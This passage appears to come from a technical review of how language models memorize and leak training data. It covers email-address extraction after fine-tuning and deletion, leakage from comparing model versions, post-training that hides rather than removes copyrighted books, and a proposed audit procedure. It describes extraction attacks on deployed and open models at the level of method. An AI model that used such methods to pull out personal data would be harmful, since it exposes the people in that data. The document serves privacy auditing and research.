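Borkar and colleagues simulated new users opting in by fine-tuning GPT-2-XL ten times on the same text with different numbers of Enron addresses. They shuffled the addresses, then gave the first model 10% of them, the second 20%, and so on up to 100%, so each dataset included all the addresses in the smaller ones. Every model started from the same base model, trained for three passes through its data, and received the same prompts.

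The model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. If the risk to each address had stayed the same, doubling the number of addresses would have raised the count to only 114, so the average risk was about 2.5 times as high in the second model. These counts come from top-k sampling, with each token drawn from the 40 most probable. With greedy decoding, the count also rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

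The addresses already in the data also became easier to extract. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how many of the smaller dataset's addresses each model produced. In 41 of the 45 pairs, the model trained on more addresses produced more of these. The largest increase, for the first 10% of addresses, was more than sevenfold. The starting count was probably small, since even the model trained on half of the addresses produced only 57.

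If the two models in each pair were equally likely to produce more, a result as lopsided as 41 out of 45 would occur less than once in 100 million tries. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they all come from the same ten models, so one unusually leaky model could affect nine comparisons. The trend is convincing, though less certain than the calculation implies.

It is harder to tell why the older addresses came out more often. Some may be correct guesses, especially if a model trained on more addresses also writes more addresses. The addresses left out of the smaller datasets could serve as matched controls to test this.

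### Removing addresses

To test deletion, Borkar and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model 25,000 fixed prompts with greedy decoding and recorded every address it produced. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the base model again on the rest, and repeated the test. The new model did not produce the deleted addresses, but it did produce others. They deleted these too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the model produced no more addresses in response to these prompts, although different prompts or sampling might still have extracted some.

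People who ask for deletion are not necessarily the ones whose addresses leak, so the researchers also deleted a random 10% of the addresses. The retrained model again produced addresses that the original model had not.

Retraining can change a model's outputs slightly even when the data stay the same. As a control, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data, with the same starting weights, data order and settings. In all five trials, for both kinds of deletion, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the controls. By chance alone, five out of five would happen about 3% of the time.

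The control doesn't account for everything a deletion changes. The researchers joined their passages into one long text and cut it into blocks of 128 tokens. Unless something fills the gap, deleting a ten-token address shifts all the later text by ten tokens, so the model trains on different blocks. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that avoids this by recording a training run and replaying it with a dummy sequence in place of each deleted record. The dummy contributes nothing to the training loss, and everything else keeps its position. When the system replayed a Pythia run with nothing deleted, it reproduced all 162 million weights exactly. Repeating the email experiment this way would isolate the effect of the deletion, but it would require a log from the original run.

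Borkar and colleagues think the newly exposed addresses were already close to extractable. They measured each address's perplexity, the exponential of its negative mean log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text. In the original model, the addresses that were extracted only after a deletion had perplexities similar to those of addresses extracted at the start, and lower than those of addresses that were never extracted.

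A small change in the weights could be enough to make greedy decoding output such an address. Almost any change to the training data might shift the weights enough, which would explain why random deletions also had an effect. A company that recorded probabilities as well as greedy outputs could have identified these addresses as risks in the first audit.

Extraction rose when the data contained more addresses, yet deleting some addresses exposed others. These results are compatible because a deletion can lower the average risk while raising it for particular people.

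### The onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues had already found something similar with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labelled photographs, and LiRA, the membership test that compares models trained with and without an example. Each classifier took 16 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so they could train 200,000 of them on random subsets and measure precisely how easy each image was to detect. They then removed the 5,000 easiest images, many of them odd or mislabelled, and repeated the procedure.

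At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test originally detected 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain after the removal. The rate for those 45,000 was expected to stay at 0.1%, but it rose to 0.6% because removing the exposed images made some of the remaining ones easier to detect.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Noise in the measurements: two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 easiest images.
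- A smaller dataset: removing 5,000 random images left the test's success almost unchanged.
- Spare capacity: if removing memorized images had freed the model to memorize others, adding 5,000 new oddities should have used up that room and protected the rest. Mislabelled images from another collection did not have this effect.
- Duplicates: the effect remained after the researchers removed 5,275 duplicate images.

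They suggest instead that an image can look ordinary next to stranger ones and become an outlier once those are removed. A support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, works like this by design. It draws a boundary between two groups using only the examples closest to that boundary, and if someone removes those, the next closest take over. The effect was also local in the image experiments. For ten strongly affected images, removing 25 carefully chosen others produced more than half of the increase in detectability that came from removing all 5,000.

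The image and email address results are less alike than their shared name suggests. Removing random images had almost no effect on the classifiers, but removing random addresses did expose new ones in the language model. This may have less to do with layers of outliers than with addresses so close to the threshold that almost any retraining could push them over it.

The consequence for an auditor is much the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues argue that a privacy audit applies only to the exact dataset the model trained on. The plumber's address might no longer get a low score after the developer fulfills other people's deletion requests, even though his own post is unchanged.

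Later work supports the concern about people whose data remain. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a membership test became up to 11.13% more accurate at identifying retained examples after unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical worst case in which, for certain tasks, someone who controls a very small number of records could reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions, even if the operator retrains perfectly each time. Perfect retraining therefore cannot by itself guarantee everyone else's privacy. The result doesn't show that a language model would leak this much, because Cohen, Kohen and colleagues constructed the tasks to test definitions of safe deletion.

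### What two versions reveal together

A simple average shows why an update can leak information. Suppose a firm reports that its 99 employees earn 50,000 on average, then hires one person and reports an average of 50,400 for all 100. Neither figure reveals anyone's salary, but together they give the new employee's as

100 × 50,400 − 99 × 50,000 = 90,000.

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses averages in this way to explain experiments with classifiers. The researchers tried to determine whether an example belonged to the data added in an update. For a classifier of clothing images, their accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, without the extra information from updates and 79% with it. The risk was greater when the new data differed sharply from the old. If a company added posts from a plumbing forum to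 the training data of a model trained mostly on news, those posts would probably stand out more than additional news would.

Language models leak in a similar way. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, added invented five-word phrases to 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They scored each phrase by adding up how much the update raised the probability of each word, so the maximum score was 5. The results for one phrase were:

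| How the researchers updated the model | Score with 5 copies | Score with 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch on old and new data | 0.22–0.23 | 3.03–3.04 |
| Continued training on new data only | 0.34–0.52 | 3.25–3.56 |
| Continued training on new data, then on more public text | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover updates with different amounts of ordinary public text mixed in. When the researchers retrained from scratch, even doubling the dataset with public text hardly changed the score, so a company can't rely on a large update to hide a few private messages. Training on more public text afterwards worked much better, presumably because the model forgot much of the phrase. This works only if the company keeps the intermediate version private.

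Having the model from both before and after an update could make the added text much easier to find. One phrase occurred six times in a set of newsgroup messages that the researchers added to the Reddit data. Starting from the phrase's first word, a search that used both models ranked the phrase second, while a search that used only the updated model did not place it in the top 10,000.

These were small models by current standards, and the largest dataset had 103 million tokens. A single post in a modern training run leaves a much fainter signal. Banaei and colleagues compared OLMo 2 1B with its public checkpoint from before mid-training and could identify very few such documents. Comparing versions is therefore more of a concern for small, specialized updates and repeated text. For instance, an employee with access to a company's fine-tuned model can often download the public model it came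 from and compare the two.

### Comparing versions after a deletion

Deleting data creates the same kind of difference in reverse. If the plumber asks a company to delete his post and it retrains the model without the post, the new version should give his address a lower probability. Someone who still has the old version could notice the drop. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that honouring a deletion request could therefore expose the data it concerns.

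In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this with exact unlearning, which means retraining without the deleted data. They fine-tuned two pre-trained language models on several datasets, then started again from the original pre-trained models and fine-tuned them without a tenth of the data. The updated models alone revealed almost none of the deleted text. The old models revealed considerably more, and using both versions together revealed still more, in some cases about twice as much as the old model alone. Using both helped less when the old model had already strongly memorized the text.

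Most of the deleted text extracted in these tests was therefore already available from the old version before the deletion. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the first half of each text and could see the models' probabilities. For the plumber, deletion still protects his address from everyone who has only the new version. How much that helps him depends on how many people kept the old version, which is a much bigger problem for downloadable weights than for a chatbot whose operator can switch the old version off. Even after the operator switches it off, an attacker may have saved the probabilities from earlier queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that a service could reduce the leakage by returning only some of its predictions.

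Verifying a deletion can also compromise privacy. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing the likelihood that two versions of a model assign to a text, and using the gap as evidence that a developer removed it. But a gap large enough to prove the deletion also reveals that the text was once in the training data. An unlearned model can reveal this even without the old version, for example if it refuses to discuss one person or assigns unusually low probability to their details.

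Deletion may also reduce privacy for people who never asked for it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to both the original and the unlearned model made it easier to tell whether retained examples had been in training. With a longer series of versions, an attacker may also learn when someone's data was added and removed. *Timing is Everything* (2026) reconstructs this history from a model's confidence in an example across successive updates, and finds that comparing only neighbouring versions gives inaccurate results. These dates could be sensitive if, for example, the data was a post from a patients' support group.

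### Text that only some versions produce

Besides comparing several versions of a model, an attacker can query each one and combine the outputs. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) measured this on Pythia and OLMo models. They took passages from early in training and tested only later checkpoints, so each one had already trained on every passage. When they counted a passage as extracted if at least one checkpoint produced it, the extraction rate was more than 1.5 times that of any single checkpoint.

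They then prompted the models with the text just before each of 2,000 personal details from the Pile. The best single model produced the correct detail within 100 tokens 22.16% of the time. Using several checkpoints raised the rate to 33.07%, which is about 218 more details than the best single model. Combining models of different sizes gave 30.97%.

This is the most direct evidence that other versions can leak what the tested one does not. However, more attempts also give more chances to guess correctly. Running the same test on details that were not in the training data would show how much of the increase came from guessing. The researchers also checked each answer against the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to work out which of several answers was correct.

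Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction but did not prevent it. When More and colleagues combined results across prompts, model sizes and checkpoints, they extracted about as much training data from the deduplicated Pythia models as the best single test did from the standard ones.

### An update with little effect on older text

Ordinary updates do not always make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Barmina and colleagues examined DFM Decoder, the Danish-language model built from Comma. Its developers continued Comma's pre-training for 30 billion tokens in three stages. Two-thirds of the text came from Dynaword, a Danish collection, and the rest came from Common Pile, the mainly English collection used to train Comma originally.

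Long matches with Common Pile became slightly rarer. When the models were prompted with real training prefixes, 13.6% of Comma's outputs and 11.4% of DFM Decoder's contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens from the collection. The researchers also compared each of the first two stages with the final model, using three measures and five kinds of prompt. Six of these 30 comparisons showed a significant difference, where one or two would be expected by chance, and the differences had no consistent direction.

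Memorization of Dynaword, the collection the developers were adding, meanwhile grew steadily. With real prefixes, the average longest match rose from 22.8 tokens after the first stage to 24.1 after the second and 25.4 at the end. A measure of near-verbatim copying rose from 0.038 to 0.043 and then 0.046. The developers drew about 20 billion training tokens from the collection, which contains roughly 7 billion, so the model probably trained on much of it more than once.

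These results are good evidence against a general rule that more training exposes old data. They are less informative about email addresses, because many of the long matches were licences, code and templates, and the added text was not full of addresses resembling older ones. Keeping Common Pile in the mixture may also have slowed the forgetting of older text. Some older passages could still have become extractable for the first time even though the overall rate fell.

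## What post-training conceals, keeps and adds

After continued pre-training, a model like DFM Decoder still continues whatever text it receives. Post-training changes both how a model responds and what it has memorized, which makes an extraction test harder to interpret. An assistant that fails to reproduce a training text may have forgotten it, or may still have it memorized but respond in some other way. It may also have memorized new text from the post-training data.

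### Text that a chat model holds back

Discoverable extraction relies on a model's tendency to continue a passage. A chat model has learned to answer instead, so it might respond to the opening of a forum post with a summary or a refusal. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that chat models tend not to emit training data under standard extraction procedures.

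A very small drop in a text's mean log-likelihood can be enough to hide it from sampling. Suppose a base model produces a certain 50-token suffix in 60% of attempts and almost always gets the first token right. After post-training, it starts with a refusal 99.9% of the time, but if it starts the suffix, it continues as before. The suffix now appears in 0.06% of attempts, so a 90% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,800 attempts instead of three. The suffix's mean log-likelihood has fallen by only 0.14 nats per token, all of it from the first token.

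Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that a deployed assistant, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, still held training text that it did not normally output. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers compared the assistant's outputs with 9 terabytes of text from four large open datasets, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*. A long exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but this check misses training text that is not in those datasets. The researchers extracted over 10,000 training examples for about $200 in queries, according to *Alpaca against Vicuna* (Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024).

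### Copyrighted books before and after post-training

Nasr and colleagues could not test gpt-3.5-turbo's base model. Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) could test both models on the same copyrighted books. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested it again on books by other authors.

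In their main procedure, the researchers split each book into excerpts of 300–500 words and had GPT-4o summarize every excerpt. They then asked the model under test to write each passage from its summary, 100 times. A word in the book counted as covered if it fell within a run of at least five consecutive words that also appeared in an output. Runs that the summary already contained did not count. The score is

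coverage = covered words / all words in the book.

| Llama 3.1 405B weights | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base | Up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The researchers conclude that post-training hid the memorized text of the books without removing it. Two French novels showed the same pattern, even though the fine-tuning text was in English.

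To find out which kinds of fine-tuning make models reproduce memorized books again, Liu and colleagues compared different training texts on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave results close to those with Murakami. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well, while training on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, because the models had almost certainly trained on Woolf before, but not on the machine-written stories.

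Cooper's alternative explanation is that training on real literary prose may make a model better at turning a detailed summary into book-like wording. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories also raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, though its longest match stayed at 18 words, and led DeepSeek to produce a 90-word match. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models' training cutoff would help separate the two explanations, because those novels are literary prose the models have not seen.

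### What five-word matches can prove

Cooper, who also led the work on false-positive thresholds for extraction, does not consider the coverage score a valid measure of memorization. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a capable writer will often match five-word phrases by chance. The summaries make such matches more likely because they supply the names, events and order of the original passage. Removing five-word runs that appear in the summary does not stop a model from reassembling shorter pieces of it.

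Cooper was criticizing an earlier version of the paper, and the match lengths reported in the revised version support much of the criticism. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. But 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, so those long matches covered about 2.7% of a typical book. There were exceptions. Matches of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

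The revised paper estimates how much coverage arises by chance by comparing each book with outputs that fine-tuned models wrote for an unrelated book. The average was 11.1%, about the same as the lowest scores for the instruction-tuned Llama model, so those scores may not reflect any recall. This estimate is probably too low for the main experiments, where the models wrote from summaries of the book being tested, which could have leaked its wording. Cooper recommends repeating the whole procedure on books that were not in the training data.

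Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the summaries are not responsible for the longer matches. The overlap between a summary and its excerpt was almost uncorrelated with the length of the longest match (correlations between −0.04 and 0.09). Also, 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one in the prompt. Neither result applies to the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage.

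Chance matches cannot easily explain why Llama's score dropped from as much as 92.0% to at most 24.5%, since the same kind of score was used for both sets of weights. Such matches might explain part of the later recovery, because fine-tuning on machine-written stories tripled GPT-4o's score without producing longer matches. The drop is therefore good evidence of concealment, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how much text the model had memorized.

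Cooper accepts the general point that fine-tuning can bring out previously memorized data, and calls it well established. An earlier experiment by Javier Rando, for example, recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT. Cooper's strongest objections concern copyright. By Cooper's estimate, generating the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and the outputs were scattered fragments that only someone with the book could put in order. That is a good reason to doubt that the outputs could replace the book, but it doesn't show whether the weights still hold the text.

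### From books to personal data

Models train on most personal data less often than on a well-known novel. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.704 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and its average coverage. Of their 81 test books, 80 were in at least one of two large pirated collections, and popular books are also quoted across the web. The plumber's post appears only once, and in OLMo 2 1B a single exposure made each token only about 2% more probable. That leaves very little for post-training to conceal or for fine-tuning to restore.

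The comparison is closer for an email address that appears on hundreds of pages. *The Janus Interface* (2023) observes that preference training makes direct requests for personal data much less successful, and asks whether someone could recover the data by fine-tuning the model on other text. More recent experiments suggest they could, because models produced more Enron email addresses after further fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning on unrelated facts.

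The model in the fine-tuning experiment had also learned the addresses at that stage, and Wei and colleagues caution that memorization behaves differently in fine-tuning than in pre-training. A model may also guess an email address in a standard format without having memorized it, which is the same problem Cooper identified with five-word matches.

### What survives reinforcement learning

For documents that OLMo 2 1B saw once in mid-training, 89% of the average likelihood advantage survived post-training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied more strongly memorized text, which a model had seen in supervised fine-tuning and could reproduce almost word for word. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, and 6,554 synthetic Python programs. About 1,500 of the programs contained one of 100 invented file paths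 with a person's name in it, as a stand-in for personal data.

An example counted as memorized if the model's greedy output was within a 10% edit distance of the original, while a control model that had not trained on these examples failed to come that close. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. Training tries to maximize the average of

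r(x, y) − α × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. A larger α makes the penalty stronger.

Before reinforcement learning, the model produced the invented file paths in 54.8% of completions. Afterwards it did so in 54.8% with the strongest penalty (α = 0.5), 46.8% with a weaker one (0.1) and 12.6% with the weakest (0.005). Of the 319 memorized examples without such paths, 43% to 47% stayed memorized, and the penalty made little difference. Pappu and colleagues say in their abstract that most memorized examples survive, which fits the file paths under the two stronger penalties but not these other programs.

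The researchers measured outputs, not probabilities, so they could not tell whether the model had forgotten the remaining examples or was concealing them. A reward that favours different code could change the model's first choice while leaving the memorized line nearly as probable as before. A company would normally set the strength of the penalty with performance in mind, but the result means that this setting can also change how much personal data its assistant outputs.

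### Which stages add new text

Pappu and colleagues also used the synthetic programs at different stages of preference training. The table shows how many examples the resulting assistants reproduced:

| Where the examples entered training | Programs without the invented paths | Invented file paths |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model for RLHF | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

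The reward model had learned its examples well, but it gives the assistant only a single score per answer, which is very little information from which to reconstruct a line of code. Direct preference training adjusts the assistant's probabilities to favour the preferred answers, without a separate reward model. The researchers tested one version of it, identity preference optimization, and recommend RLHF as the safer choice for sensitive preference data.

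The comparison is imperfect because the direct method's results come from Gemma models with two and seven billion weights, while the other two rows come from Gemini Nano-1. It is also unclear why the models memorized so many of the other programs and so few of the file paths under direct training. An auditor who looked only at the file paths would have found little difference between the two preference methods.

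During reinforcement learning, the assistant also trains on prompts, which may come from real users. Even with the weakest penalty and 70 passes through the data, the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of these prompts. The rate stayed below 1% in the larger Gemini Pro. Customers' own fine-tuning may carry more risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) highlights a risk that it describes as largely unexplored, from personal data that appear only in the inputs and are irrelevant to the task. For example, a company might train a model to sort support tickets by topic without noticing that the tickets contain phone numbers.

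### Post-training data with small changes

A model can also give back post-training data in a slightly different form. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated text from OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match among the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning. They first measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

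similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text.

With the usual threshold of 0.9, they found hardly any memorization in 100,000 outputs. But this measure heavily penalizes superficial changes. A 200-character exam question with 30 characters changed in its answer options scores 0.85, so it isn't counted as memorized even if the problem is the same. In one real case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution with different wrong answers, and scored only 0.699.

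The researchers then used an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The arithmetic question scored 0.986 for similarity, above their threshold of 0.95. By their conservative estimate, both exact and approximate string matching undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold, so the 10% edit allowance in Google's Gemma audits would not solve the problem.

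Some of the additional matches may not be memorized. A model trained on thousands of similar exam questions could write one very close to a question it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues set their threshold for near-verbatim matches using text from outside the training data, and the same approach would work for embedding scores. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold by inspecting examples.

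Whether the tenfold undercount matters for privacy depends on the kind of data. If a user described an illness to a chatbot and the company trained on the conversation, a reworded version could still identify the user. Small differences matter much more for the plumber's address. If the model wrote 4417 instead of 4471, an embedding score would probably change little, but a message sent to the incorrect address would not reach him.

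Barbero and colleagues also examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model trained from a Qwen base model by reinforcement learning. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word, and the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. This need not conflict with the low rate that Pappu and colleagues found, since a low rate still allows some verbatim copies. Training on many mathematics questions could also make unseen ones more probable, so comparing these increases with those for similar questions left out of training would show how much came from memorization.

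### False statements the model wrote itself

During reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so it can memorize text that was never in a dataset. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied this in six open models that reason in writing before answering factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona but answered the question correctly, training reinforced the false statement along with the rest of the text.

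The researchers extracted false statements from correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, in which the false statement counted as the right choice. They tested the models at the start and at eight later checkpoints. For a false statement h, the memorization score is

m(h) = average recall at checkpoints after h − recall at the last checkpoint before h.

Recall of the reinforced false statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that the models made on questions left out of training. Log-probability also jumped at the next checkpoint for the reinforced statements but not for the others. Recall rose nearly as much for statements that a model had immediately corrected in its reasoning as for those it had left uncorrected. A further pass through the training data generally did not reduce recall, and adding a small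 KL penalty lowered the average increase by only 0.52 points in the experiment that tested it.

This experiment is useful partly because it includes a control group and a series of checkpoints. It concerned false facts, not personal data, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a statement from a list might not produce it unprompted. The same mechanism could plausibly reinforce a real address that a model recalled while reasoning, or a false claim about a real person. An auditor who searched only the developer's datasets would not find the false claim, because the model generated it during training.

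### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, describes models fine-tuned on invented biographies containing personal data and then trained to follow instructions. Better verbatim memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage through chat. Models that were better at using the information they had learned leaked it more easily, even when they were smaller. Some kinds of personal detail were also easier to extract than others.

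The Hubble models, for example, could complete a person's ID code when given the full biography but not when given only the name. Similarly, one model might finish the plumber's post correctly but be unable to answer a question about his email address, while another might answer the question without being able to recite the post.

Extraction tests on the base model and questions put to the assistant are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The biographies do not show that verbatim memorization is harmless, since a user can still paste the beginning of a document, and further fine-tuning may change which prompts work.

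### Auditing the base and post-trained weights together

If a developer tests the same texts on both sets of weights, with similar unseen texts as controls, there are four possible results:

| Base model | Assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the text | Produces the text | Post-training kept it |
| Produces the text | Does not | Post-training concealed it or made the model forget it |
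| Does not | Produces the text | Post-training added it, or brought out text the base model already held |
| Does not | Does not | Neither model memorized it, or the tests were too weak |

Probabilities can help distinguish concealment from forgetting. Let the advantage G be the mean log-likelihood of the training texts minus that of the controls. The share of the advantage that remains after post-training is G_assistant / G_base. Suppose the training texts and controls score −1.0 and −2.5 nats per token in the base model, and −1.4 and −2.6 in the assistant. The advantage has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, so 80% remains, even if the assistant never outputs any of the texts. Subtracting the controls' score matters because post-training can make all web text less probable, whether or not the model trained on it.

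When only the assistant produces a text, the developer can check which stage's data contained it. This requires taking a separate sample from the post-training data, asking the assistant ordinary questions, and looking for reworded matches.

Published company audits mostly cover pre-trained weights, so they can detect text that post-training later conceals but not text that it adds. An audit of only the assistant would catch some of the added text but could miss almost everything that Llama's instruction tuning had hidden. Auditing the base model is particularly useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its assistant, because fine-tuning may bring back text that the base model readily produces. Developers normally have both sets of weights already, so they could audit both without saving more checkpoints.

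## Tracking memorization during a production training run

An audit of the base model and the assistant measures memorization at two points in training. To track memorization between them, a developer has to choose the test texts before training starts. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps, usually on small models, but no published company audit combines them.

### A procedure

The developer first samples the training documents it will track, called probes. A uniform sample would contain very little from small sources or short stages of training, so the developer should sample separately from each source and training period. With four kinds of source and 25 periods, for example, 50,000 probes would make 100 groups of 500. The plumber's post might fall into one of the forum groups. The developer should also mark any personal details in the probes, so that it can score an address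 separately from the text around it. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with names, phone numbers and other details in student essays.

For the matched controls, the developer picks another 50,000 documents at random from the same sources and keeps them out of training. The developer also has to search the remaining data for near-copies of these controls.

Next, the developer plants canaries in the data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can inspect these strings without compromising any user's privacy, and can repeat them to measure the risk to secrets that several people share. Google has planted strings of random tokens in its own models' training data. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that random strings lead companies to underestimate leakage, because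 models memorize other strings more easily. One of their alternatives is an ordinary passage followed by a token that occurs nowhere else in the training data. In a small Qwen model, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate detected 49.6% of their best planted strings and 4.2% of random ones.

Strings like these measure something close to the worst case. Invented forum posts with invented addresses would give a better idea of the plumber's risk, so a developer should plant both kinds.

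At each checkpoint, the developer scores every text and calculates how much more the probes have gained since before their exposure than the controls have. In OLMo 2 1B, a comparison that used an earlier checkpoint as its baseline needed 87 pairs to detect the average effect of one exposure, 0.022 nats per token. With 500 pairs per group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about

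0.022 × √(87/500) ≈ 0.009 nats per token.

That is enough to see the effect of a typical single exposure and some of the forgetting that follows, but not to track the effect until it disappears.

The developer can also estimate extraction risk from the same scores, but still has to generate text for a subset of tests to see what memorized material the model produces in response to unrelated prompts or in reworded form.

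Finally, the developer retests probes from every earlier stage after merging, after post-training and after each refresh. This is necessary because, as Li and colleagues stress, a low recovery rate does not mean that the memorized data has been deleted from the model.

| Step | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Probes grouped by time of exposure, with random controls | Banaei and colleagues, in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training |
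| Planted strings | Google, in its own models; researchers, in fine-tuning |
| Scores at many checkpoints | Research on open models |
| Extraction at every checkpoint | Fine-tuning experiments with email addresses |
| Retests after merging or post-training | Research on OLMo 2 models |
| Retests of all earlier stages after every refresh | Proposal |
| All of these steps in one production run | Proposal |

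### The cost of scoring

Running a text through a model takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations per weight and token, and training on it takes about 6. For a model with P weights, scoring 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens at 24 checkpoints therefore takes

100,000 × 1,000 × 24 × 2P = 4.8 × 10⁹ P operations.

A training run of 50 billion tokens takes 3 × 10¹¹ P operations, so scoring adds 1.6% to the compute. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, it adds about 0.005%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the model, because training and scoring operations are both proportional to P.

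The second figure is a little misleading, because 24 checkpoints in a 15-trillion-token run would be 625 billion tokens apart. In OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, most of the effect of an exposure disappeared within a few tens of billions of tokens. Scoring every 25 billion tokens would require 600 checkpoints and add about 0.13%. The developer could reduce this by scoring each group often just after its exposure and rarely later.

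Generating text adds little computation. A test as large as the one in the email experiments takes 6.7 million tokens per checkpoint, compared with 100 million for scoring, although generation uses the hardware less efficiently.

A twin model trained without the probes would be by far the most expensive addition, since it doubles the cost of whichever stage it covers. Most developers couldn't afford a twin of a whole pre-training run. But a twin of a 50-billion-token mid-training stage would add only about 0.3% to the cost of a 15-trillion-token run, and in OLMo 2 1B such a twin reduced the number of pairs needed from 87 to 13. A developer that wants precise measurements could reasonably pay for a twin of that stage alone.

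### Old checkpoints and outside auditors

A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 24 checkpoints need 5.8 terabytes and a thousand need 240 terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's running averages, which usually take up several times as much space as the weights. A company that can train such a model can afford this storage, but it will have many more files to protect.

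The OLMo and Pythia experiments showed that old checkpoints can reveal more than the released model. The developer can avoid much of this risk by scoring each checkpoint during the run, then deleting the weights and keeping the scores. Even a separate score for every token of every text at 24 checkpoints takes up less than 10 gigabytes. But nobody can later try a new kind of prompt on the deleted checkpoints, or resume training from one to find out why an address emerged. A sensible compromise might be to keep the weights from the end of each stage under tight access controls and delete the rest after scoring.

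The probe texts also need protection. They contain real people's details, selected because they are sensitive, so a leak of these texts would be worse than a leak of most of the training data. If one of those people asks for deletion, the developer may have to delete text it would need for a retest.

Planted strings make both internal and outside audits easier because they expose nobody. An auditor could write 2,000 strings, choose half by coin flip for the developer to insert, and later receive the model's probabilities for all of them at each checkpoint. The auditor would not need the weights or the rest of the training data. But if the developer secretly left the strings out, the model would appear to have memorized none of them. To guard against this, the auditor could ask for some strings to appear hundreds of times. In the Hubble experiments, 256 copies made inserted biographies perfectly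 distinguishable from unseen ones, so finding no sign of such strings would suggest that something had gone wrong with the test. This proposed arrangement would not stop a developer from inserting only the heavily repeated strings.

### The argument for studying training

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman and colleagues make a scientific case for this kind of work. They complain that researchers usually ask why a finished model produced a given output, when they should ask why it developed that behaviour. An explanation of the training process could apply to every model that process produces, not just one set of weights.

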